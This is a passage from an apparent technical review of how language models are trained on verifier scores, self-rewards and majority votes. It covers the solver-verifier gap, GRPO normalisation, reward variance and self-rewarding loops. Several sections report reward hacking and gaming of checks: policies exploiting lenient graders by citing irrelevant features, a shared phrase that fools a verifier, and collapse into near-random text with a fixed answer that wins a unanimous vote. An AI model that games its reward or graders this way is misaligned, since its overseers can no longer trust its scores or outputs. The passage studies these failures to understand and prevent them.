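The two studies also measure different things. Davidson and colleagues mostly compare accuracy at recognising answers with accuracy at producing them, using candidate answers they supplied. Even if recognition is much more accurate than production, the verifier may not be a useful filter. For example, if a policy is right 10% of the time, a verifier that rejects every answer is 90% accurate but selects nothing.

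In their tests, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If those rates held for its own answers to each question, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy to 87%. But a model is likely to find its own wrong answers plausible, so it would probably accept more of them. And if it always got half of the games right and always got the other half wrong, choosing among its answers to the same question would not improve accuracy.

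Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether sampling and selecting answers improves factual accuracy. Their results are a good reason to repeat the earlier test on facts with moderate coverage, but its finding still holds for models grading their own answers to trivia questions. They also found that more reasoning effort barely improved recall or overall verification accuracy.

### How training uses up the gap

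In the worked example, 64% of the policy's answers are correct after it has absorbed the gain. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, it would accept 512 of 640 correct answers and 108 of 360 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers would be 82.6%, a gap of 18.6 points, and further rounds would take the policy close to 100%.

The error rates can change, because the policy has learned from the verdicts. Suppose the verifier's verdict on a given answer never changes, and training reproduces the distribution of accepted answers perfectly. The verifier then accepts every answer the policy gives, so its true and false positive rates are both 100%, the gap between them is zero, and accuracy stays at 64%.

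Real graders can be close to this case. When Song and colleagues graded each answer 64 times, the larger Qwen-1.5 models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. They also trained four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K for several rounds, using written yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With multiple-choice grading, which they tried on the 7B model, the gap fell almost to zero after one round. Multiple-choice grading tended to push accuracy on a question towards 0% or 100% right away, while written verdicts raised accuracy slightly on most questions.

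In the first round, the accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting, because fine-tuning had taught the models to put their answers where the marking program checked. Anyone who only compared accuracy before and after training would have credited this extra gain to the verifier, so it is better to measure the gap separately.

The rounds also reduced the variety of the answers. The researchers tracked this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Suppose a policy gets each of two questions right 40% of the time, so sixteen samples almost always include a correct answer. If training makes it always right on one question and always wrong on the other, pass@1 rises from 40% to 50%, but pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The policy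 no longer produces the correct answers it would need to recover on the second question.

Wrong verdicts seem to cause this loss. Pass@k fell when Song and colleagues filtered the 7B model's answers using the 72B model as the verifier, but not when they filtered them using true labels. It fell because the stronger model still accepted some wrong answers and the policy concentrated on them.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with differential equations. They measure uncertainty instead of accuracy. U_s is the average negative log-probability of an answer that the policy samples, and U_v is the same quantity for an answer selected from a batch. To select it, the model grades the answers itself, and the program drops those with low grades and keeps the one with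 the lowest uncertainty per token. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the model assumes

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

where t counts training epochs and α, β, k and b are constants. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the policy catches up with its selected answers. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives

G(t) = (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k

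The gap shrinks quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches b/k, which need not be zero. Over the whole run, U_s falls α/(α−β) times as much as the gap does. If α is twice β and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, U_s falls by 0.8 and U_v by 0.4.

The team trained four small models from the Phi and Llama families for ten epochs, mainly on mathematics, and fitted exponential curves to the uncertainties. The curves explained more than 90% of the variation. They describe the runs well, but the fit is weak support for the mechanism, since many training processes slow down in roughly this way. The equations also oddly imply that, for a given starting U_v, a policy that begins with higher uncertainty ends with lower uncertainty, because its larger gap drives more improvement.

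Uncertainty is also an unreliable substitute for correctness. The training loss is U_v itself, so training lowers U_v whether or not the selected answers are right. In most runs accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with Phi-4-mini going from 73.4% to 88.5% on the GSM8K training questions. But on MATH, which has harder problems, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini began to fall after several epochs of training with true-or-false verdicts. Their uncertainty kept falling, so a developer who tracked only the uncertainty gap would have missed the decline. Sun and colleagues suspect that the selection step had picked confident wrong answers.

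### Answers the policy has yet to give

A positive gap is measured on the policy's current answers. Training changes those answers, and the verifier may not grade the new ones as well. Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they kept the verifier fixed and used a stronger generator, because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect. As its policy improves, a frozen ORM has the same problem.

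The initial test can also miss a rare mistake that later becomes common. Suppose that 6 of the 600 wrong answers in the worked example share an opening phrase that makes the verifier accept them every time. The verifier still accepts 180 wrong answers in total and 80% of the correct ones, so the measured gap is still 24 points. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the total to 100%, accuracy climbs to about 95% after five rounds. By then few other wrong answers remain, but the ratio of answers with the phrase to correct answers grows by a factor of 1.25 each round, so answers with the phrase outnumber correct ones after nineteen rounds.

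The verifier's error rate for each kind of answer is the same at the end as at the start, and the average score it gives rises throughout. The developers would have to label new answers from the policy during training to see accuracy fall.

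## Keeping enough difference between scores to learn from

A verifier with a positive gap can help improve the policy, but the policy gradient uses only the differences between the scores in a group. Those differences tend to shrink during training because the policy gives more and more answers that the verifier accepts. The updates can then stop or consist mostly of noise, even if the verifier ranks every pair of answers correctly.

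### Groups with identical scores

If all eight answers in a group score 1, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the GRPO formula would divide zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by setting the advantages to zero or by adding a small constant to the standard deviation. *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that the second method also gives every answer an advantage of zero. The same happens when all eight answers score 0, so the policy gets no correction on questions it always fails.

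*ExTra* (2026) notes that when every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the KL penalty, if the recipe includes one, is the only term left in the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

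Let a be the share of the policy's answers to a question that the verifier accepts. The chance that n independent answers all get the same verdict is

aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ

For eight answers, this is under 1% when a is 0.5, 43% when a is 0.9 and 92% when a is 0.99. The formula depends on the acceptance rate, not the accuracy, so updates stop both when the verifier accepts everything and when the policy has mastered the question. The two cases look the same from the scores alone. With majority voting, updates also stop when nearly all the answers agree.

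Developers can at least see when scores stop differing by tracking the fraction of prompts whose sampled answers don't all get the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines this measure, which any training program can log.

### Small differences and full-sized updates

Exact ties are rare with an ORM because it outputs a probability. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the size of the gap between them. Four scores of 0.98 and four of 0.97 therefore give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as four scores of 1 and four of 0. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes this division as weighting each group by the inverse of its spread.

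This does no harm if the ORM reliably scores correct answers 0.98 and wrong ones 0.97, since the division then recovers a real signal. But an ORM's scores also vary with wording and layout. Suppose this adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.005, while correct answers score only 0.001 higher than wrong ones on average. A correct answer then outscores a wrong one about 56% of the time, but the policy still gets an update as large as a perfect checker would give it.

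Learned reward models for text-to-image generation often give nearly identical scores to similar images from the same prompt. Dividing by the small standard deviation of these scores magnifies meaningless differences, which the policy then over-optimises. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking.

Hand-written rewards can cause the same problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents that received a small extra reward for predictions alongside the reward for completing a task. When every attempt in a group failed, only the extra reward differed between attempts. The division enlarged it to full size, and training collapsed.

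Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), omits the division and uses only the score minus the mean. The advantages in the example are then ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for a group split between 1 and 0. Near-ties therefore barely change the policy. This is good if the differences are noise, but real differences of the same size also have little effect.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

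Razin and colleagues worked out how much a lack of separation slows training. They distinguish two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the reference reward. Reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the current policy gives to a prompt:

Var(r) = average of (r(y) − mean score)² = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))²

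where y and y′ are two independent answers from the policy. The second form shows that reward variance measures how far apart the scores of likely answers are. Accuracy depends only on their order. A group split evenly between 0.98 and 0.97 has a variance of 0.000025 and a group split between 1 and 0 has a variance of 0.25, although the ranking may be perfect in both.

Their main theorem concerns the time that policy-gradient training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. Up to constants, that time is at least

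(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold fall in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold, and a fall from 0.25 to 0.000025 raises it about 22-fold. The bound holds for any reward, including the reference reward that the training never uses. It is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, and the real slowdown can be worse.

The reason starts with the gradient itself. The gradient of the average score is the average of

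(r(y) − mean score) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x. If every likely answer scores close to the mean, the first factor is close to zero for all of them. More exactly, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient can't be longer than the standard deviation of the scores times the typical length of ∇ log π.

Razin and colleagues also show that the higher-order derivatives of the objective vanish when the variance is low. A gradient that starts small therefore can't grow quickly once the policy begins to move, so the policy stays in the flat region for a long time.

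### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

A second theorem states that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the reference reward and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. For example, suppose the policy gives each of 100 possible answers with probability 1%, and no two answers are equally good.

- The accurate model ranks all 100 correctly but spaces the scores evenly between 0.500 and 0.501. Its reward variance is about 0.00000008.
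- The inaccurate model gives the best answer a score of 1 and the rest scores very close to 0, in exactly the wrong order. It ranks only the 99 pairs that include the best answer correctly, out of 4,950, so its accuracy is 2%. Its reward variance is about 0.01.

Training on the second model's scores quickly concentrates the policy on the best answer, and the 4,851 wrongly ranked pairs have little effect. This example is deliberately extreme. If the one high-scoring answer had been bad, the policy would have learned it just as fast. Razin and colleagues stress that reward models can be good or bad teachers at almost any level of accuracy, and that accurate models are usually harder to hack.

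A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose there are two good answers, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first, while another gives a high score only to the second. Each model is useless for training a policy that almost never gives the high-scoring answer, because all the other answers get the same score. The same problem can arise with a frozen ORM during a single training run, as the policy's answers change.

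Reward variance can also collapse partway through training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a policy that can give bad answers, a mediocre one and an excellent one. With the true rewards, the policy first settles on the mediocre answer, the variance collapses and progress towards the excellent answer slows. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a low reward avoids this delay, even though it lowers the initial variance. Measuring reward variance once before training therefore isn't enough. The result also suggests that giving partial credit to mediocre answers can slow learning.

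These theorems simplify training by assuming exact gradients and very small steps, and the second and third also assume that each answer has its own adjustable parameter. The theorems also describe a policy gradient that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with preference reward models, not ORMs. As the reference reward, they used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. Some pairs came from the policy's own answers ("on-policy") and the rest from UltraFeedback. They also built a perfectly accurate model with low variance by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives the results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with all rewards converted to a common scale.

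| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the reference reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because they cover only a handful of reward models, one of which was an artificial extreme.

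For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. But with longer training on a learned model, the reference reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking.

In a second experiment, the team paired several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models of up to 8 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the reference reward didn't rise to match. High variance only makes the policy learn faster from the reward model's scores, whether or not those scores are accurate.

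For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, reward variance is a(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the verifier accepts half the answers and falls to about 0.01 when it accepts 99%. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses this to argue that the training signal is strongest on questions the policy gets right half the time.

### Two rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues introduced the loop in which one language model both answers and grades, and it loses the differences between scores in a similar way. They made the first model by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, and the team kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

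In each later round, the current model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times from 0 to 5. The program averaged each response's scores, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). It discarded the pair if their scores were equal. The first round of self-rewarding used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

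On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared the models' responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The first, second and third models had win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44%. They also became better graders, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of pairs, although no round after the first added grading examples.

The gains were smaller on tasks with definite answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the average for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their seed prompts contained too little reasoning, and that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

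They call their results preliminary. They ran only three iterations in one setting and expected the improvement to level off. The average response more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to give long responses higher scores, so part of the higher win rate may come from length. They didn't examine whether the model had learned to hack its own grading, and they did no safety evaluation.

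### When chosen and rejected responses converge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. In every round, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold, and Llama's internal representations of them grew more alike. As the policy improves, even the worst of several responses is fairly good, so the two responses in each pair differ less and less.

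Their explanation starts from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair,

−β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

where β is a constant, σ is the logistic function and r̂ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response than it did before the round. The middle factor lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the last factor is at most a constant times the distance between the internal representations of the two responses. They conclude that the whole gradient vanishes as the representations converge.

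The bound in this proof forces the gradient to zero only if its constant, which depends on the pair, stays limited as the responses converge. Nothing guarantees that for two texts made of different words. The gradient also doesn't contain the judge's scores, so the same two responses produce the same gradient whether the judge scores them 4.2 and 4.1 or 5 and 1. If two responses are equally good but differently worded, DPO will still push the policy towards one wording. The more likely danger is therefore that updates continue but follow noise, as with GRPO's division.

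The remedy widens the contrast by using better chosen responses and worse rejected ones. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response. The program then trains the current model again on the updated pairs.

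Two rounds of this took about as much compute as four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 19.69% for the ordinary method. The lead was nearly as large after correcting for response length, 27.94% to 19.92%. On Llama 3.1 70B it was much smaller, 33.66% to 32.91%.

Most of the gain came from the old rejected responses. Training with them but without the future model reached 29.06%, though it took four rounds. Replacing the model's own grading with a 13-billion-parameter external judge also improved both methods substantially, so better grading helped as well as a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses.

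Anchoring to old responses adds the assumption that the initial model's answers are worse, which is reasonable while training is working. But if the policy has picked up a habit that its own grading overrates, the old responses will lack that habit and end up as the rejected examples, so training will strengthen it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on the loop already working to some extent.

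### A saturated check and a lenient one

In these experiments, the reference reward was another model's opinion. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds a task in which a program can calculate the reward exactly. Access rules return ALLOW or BLOCK based on ten features of a request, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy being trained has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features determine each decision. The true reward combines precision (how many of the cited features matter) and recall (how many of the features that matter are cited).

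The team then made seven faulty versions of this grader and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on them, while the exact grader scored every answer in the background. Six were deliberately degraded programs and the seventh used a prompted language model to read the explanations, so none was a learned ORM.

Training on the exact reward for 150 steps raised the true reward on unseen rule sets from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another.

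| Grader | Steps without a signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 11 and 24 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision word | 137 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 68 and 51 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only recall | 75 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0 and 0 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 16 and 4 | 0.875 and 0.840 |

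The decision-word check is a plain outcome check, and nearly every answer passed it from the start. The scores were therefore identical in 137 of 150 steps, and the policy learned almost nothing, although there was much more to learn from the task. In a replication with different software, 113 of 150 steps gave no signal. A second run of that replication lost 0.094 compared with the exact reward, so a policy can drift even without a signal.

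The sufficiency and recall checks were too lenient because neither penalised irrelevant features, and the policy learned to exploit this by citing more of them. In the first run, the sufficiency score was 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. An explanation that cites all three relevant features plus five irrelevant ones has perfect recall but a precision of 3/8, which gives a combined true score of about 0.55. Once such explanations received nearly full marks every time, these runs also had no learning signal in a third to a half of all steps.

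The random misreadings are the clearest case of updates without information. They kept the scores different in every step, so no step counted as wasted by the usual measure, yet the policy ended below the one that had received almost no signal. The outdated rules gave scores that were far too low but mostly in the right order, and the policy trained on them did about as well as the one trained on the exact reward. The single run with the language-model judge also ended level with the exact-reward policy, at 0.865.

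Arunkumar and colleagues combine both problems in a rough formula,

loss in true reward ≈ β · s · u

where s is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, u is the share of steps with differing scores, and β is 1.81 for graders that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the decision-word check, s is about 0.5 and u is 13/150, which gives a loss of about 0.08. The real loss was 0.157, so the formula misses much of the drift in a run without a signal.

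The formula fitted the first set of runs well, but the same constants didn't fit the replication. The sufficiency check caused a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 in each of the ten replication runs, compared with 0.218 originally. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. All the runs also used small models on one kind of task, so the order of the graders is more trustworthy than any of the numbers.

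### Restoring information or only gradient size

**Dropping uniform groups.** *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two existing methods. DAPO samples again when all the scores in a group are the same, and GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. This keeps each update at full strength, but the program learns nothing about the prompts it drops. If the verifier accepts 90% of answers, the program needs about 176 groups of eight to get 100 useful ones. The filter can also fail unnoticed. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that if the filter checks a score that includes small extra terms, uniform groups no longer look uniform and the filter keeps them.

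Larger groups add information because they are more likely to include a rare rejected answer, but they require more sampling. If the verifier accepts 99% of answers, every answer gets the same score in 92% of groups of eight but only 53% of groups of 64.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant or dividing them by their standard deviation changes only the size of the update. Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the rewards didn't change the pattern of their results, and they warn that it amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. RL-ZVP, another method that *EP-GRPO* describes, gives non-zero advantages to groups whose answers all got the same score, based on how uncertain the policy was about each token. This restores a gradient but adds no evidence about which answer is right.

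Harder prompts restore information if the verifier can still tell right answers from wrong ones on them. *MMR1* (2025) chooses prompts partly by how much their outcomes vary, and proves that higher reward variance guarantees more expected progress on the reward. This progress is useful only if the reward is correct. A verifier that accepts answers at random half the time has the highest possible variance, so selecting prompts by variance alone would favour the questions it judges least reliably. If the policy always fails a question, training on it requires a correct answer from another source. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) gets this answer from a stronger teacher model.

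Graded scores help when the grades among accepted answers reflect real differences in quality. In the access-rule task, replacing the decision-word check with the exact reward restored the training signal because the new score also depended on the reasons. An ORM's probabilities may or may not reflect real differences in quality. One easy test is to score several rewordings of the same answer. If scores for different answers to a question vary no more than scores for the rewordings, the differences are probably noise.

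**Anchored negatives** restore contrast that the current policy no longer produces. They contain information about how the policy has changed, but the rating of that change as better or worse still comes from the verifier.

Training a reward model on new labels for the policy's own answers spreads its scores further apart and makes them more accurate on those answers. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on on-policy pairs had twice the reward variance of one trained on none, and its accuracy on the policy's answers was 66.0% instead of 58.7%. Its accuracy on the standard dataset was lower, at 63.0% instead of 76.2%, so a developer who chose by that benchmark would have picked the reward model that was worse for training the policy.

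## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer without labels can leave out the reward model and reward the policy for agreeing with itself. The reward then depends on how often the policy reaches the same result or how much probability it assigns to its own words. Researchers have studied this case more closely than any other in which the reward contains no outside information.

He and colleagues call these rewards intrinsic. They compared the majority vote with four rewards based on the policy's confidence.

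| Reward | An answer scores high when |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Its final result is the most common one in the group |
| Self-certainty | The policy's predictions for each next token are far from uniform |
| Token-level entropy | A few candidates take most of the probability at each token |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The tokens it contains have a high average log-probability |
| Probability | The product of its tokens' probabilities is high |

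### How agreement becomes certainty

Suppose the policy gives the majority answer with probability p, and the program rewards that answer with 1 and all others with 0. The exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 100%. He and colleagues write β for λ, so the majority answer's new share is

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

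and its odds are

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers call this concentration of probability "sharpening".

These percentages assume that every round reaches its optimum and measures the KL penalty from the current policy. If every round measured the penalty from the original policy instead, the share would stop at 64%. But a fixed reference policy helps little when β is small. At β = 0.005, a value He and colleagues tested, the same formula lets the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

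Their theorem states that the policy converges to the majority answer of the first round. It makes two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes.
- Each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

The theorem's main statement requires only that the share rise in every round, but a share can keep rising and still level off at 60%. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition. The paper's convergence rate also requires every update to reach its optimum. At that rate, the probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 when β = 1. If each update covers only a tenth of the distance to the optimum, the factor is about 0.94. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority rewards and warns that reward hacking follows when the policy's most likely answer is wrong.

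To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a policy on one problem at a time, with 1,024 answers per step. On all four problems they tried, the most common answer began with 7% to 15% of the votes, never lost its lead and had over 98% after 50 steps.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error in a majority vote. A small sample can miss the policy's most common answer, and that answer can itself be wrong. Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. A majority vote over seven samples picks the right answer 39% of the time, but a vote over 1,001 almost never does. More votes remove the sampling error but leave the policy's bias, which the paper describes as generally unidentifiable without external supervision.

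### Why the early gains are real

Sharpening raises accuracy when the policy's most common answers are right more often than its answers are on average. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes. The right answer is the most common one, so sharpening moves accuracy on that question towards 100%. If the policy instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sharpening moves accuracy towards zero. Over a set of questions, accuracy after full sharpening equals the share of questions on which the most common answer was right. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as getting the accuracy of a majority vote from a single response.

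*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains how a model can improve by training on its own scores. It defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, such as log-probability. In many settings this self-reward correlates with quality, but finding the highest-scoring response takes a lot of computation, a situation the paper describes as hidden knowledge. Training does the computation in advance, so the model can later produce these responses directly. This can improve accuracy a great deal without adding any information about which answers are right.

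The best-known example is the test-time training of Zuo and colleagues, who ran reinforcement learning on the test questions, using majority votes in place of the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The test has only 30 questions, so the model went from about four correct answers to about twelve. They also warn that the model may have seen the questions in pre-training, and even random rewards have raised its scores on another benchmark.

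At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The two figures differ because even when the label is wrong, a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 unless it matches that label. If all the reward errors fell on the 63% of questions with wrong labels, only about 13% of the answers to those questions got the wrong reward. The policy's wrong answers must have been very scattered.

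The 92% makes the training signal look better than it was. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, and two of them share a result while the other six are all different. The shared result becomes the label, so six of the eight rewards are correct. But GRPO gives the two matching answers an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each, so the update directly reinforces only the wrong answer that was repeated.

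Reward accuracy also falls as the policy sharpens. Once all the answers to a question agree, they all get reward 1, and those rewards are correct only if the label is correct. If 37% of the labels stayed correct, full sharpening would lower reward accuracy from 92% to 37%. In one of He and colleagues' runs, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

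Zuo and colleagues found that training could raise the policy's accuracy above that of its original majority vote. Sharpening each question separately can't do this, but real networks share parameters between questions, so training on one question can change the most likely answer to another. This happened when He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident answer was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. However, they tested only those two, and training on each of them separately had already corrected its answer, so the result may not extend to problems on which the model's confidence is misleading.

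Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of test-time training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Similarly, in the earlier two-question example, pass@1 rose while pass@16 fell.

### Longer runs and larger training sets

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems published with the DAPO method. Their standard setup sampled eight answers per problem from the policy and used no KL penalty. When they used majority voting for the reward, accuracy on three competition tests at first matched or exceeded the accuracy reached by training with the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

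The team varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers, the KL penalty and the size of each update for all five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable ones collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. With majority voting:

- 32 answers per problem led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 answers within 220, while runs with four or eight answers lasted the full pass through the data of about 260 steps.
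- Updating on one problem at a time from each batch of 64 led to collapse within 20 steps, because most updates used answers and rewards from an older version of the policy.
- A KL penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps.

The damage from larger votes fits the 55–45 example, in which taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select the policy's most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. He et al. add that a stronger majority signal makes the policy converge faster.

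The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty. The probability reward led to very short answers because it multiplies token probabilities, so every extra token lowers the score. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 35%, while a hundred have 0.003%. The two entropy rewards average over tokens instead, so the policy could raise its score by repeating predictable text.

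He and colleagues describe eventual collapse as inevitable when confidence and correctness diverge, but their experiments don't quite support this. Self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse in a run of about 260 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH problems, but self-certainty collapsed for the same model after about 200 steps. Both rewards failed in longer runs on the other models tested.

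In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues studied majority voting with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, uses the same majority-vote reward as Zuo and colleagues' test-time training. At each step, the policy generates 32 answers to each of 16 problems and is then updated once, with a small KL penalty.

The team trained separately on MATH, older AIME problems and DAPO-17k, then tested on three sets of competition problems. At its best, each run roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. When trained on MATH or AIME, the model reached the same peak accuracy with majority voting as with the answer key. On DAPO-17k, the two methods improved accuracy at about the same rate at first, but the majority-voting run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply. Its peak was about 75% of the accuracy that training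 with the key eventually reached. Accuracy also collapsed when the model trained on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

At the point of collapse, the self-assigned reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. The outputs were nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A policy that answers 7 to every problem gets the full reward each time, because the vote is always unanimous.

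### From many favourites to one template

Under the sharpening theorem, the policy converges to the answer that was originally most likely on each question. If those answers are right on 60% of the questions, accuracy levels off at 60%. The theorem doesn't predict a policy that answers 7 to everything, because that policy's most likely answer must have changed on most questions, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

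He et al. tested that assumption by training on one problem at a time, where a template shared by many problems offers no advantage. In a run on thousands of problems, one easily learned habit can increase agreement on all of them. Shafayat et al. argue that new problems keep pushing the policy to be consistent, and that on hard problems a template is easier to learn than a real solution.

This would explain why small training sets are safer. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Each problem appeared 600 times in training with the smallest set but only about once with the largest. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more all showed reward hacking. The team repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds.

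On a small training set, the policy soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given problem. The scores are then identical, so the updates stop before the policy has moved far. In He and colleagues' experiment, its KL divergence from the starting policy reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Shafayat and colleagues also found training stable on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, the model answered nearly every problem consistently, and its answers still differed between problems.

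A stable run can still settle on wrong answers. He et al. deliberately picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority-vote labels matched the answer key. Training had entrenched the errors on these problems, yet accuracy on two other tests rose.

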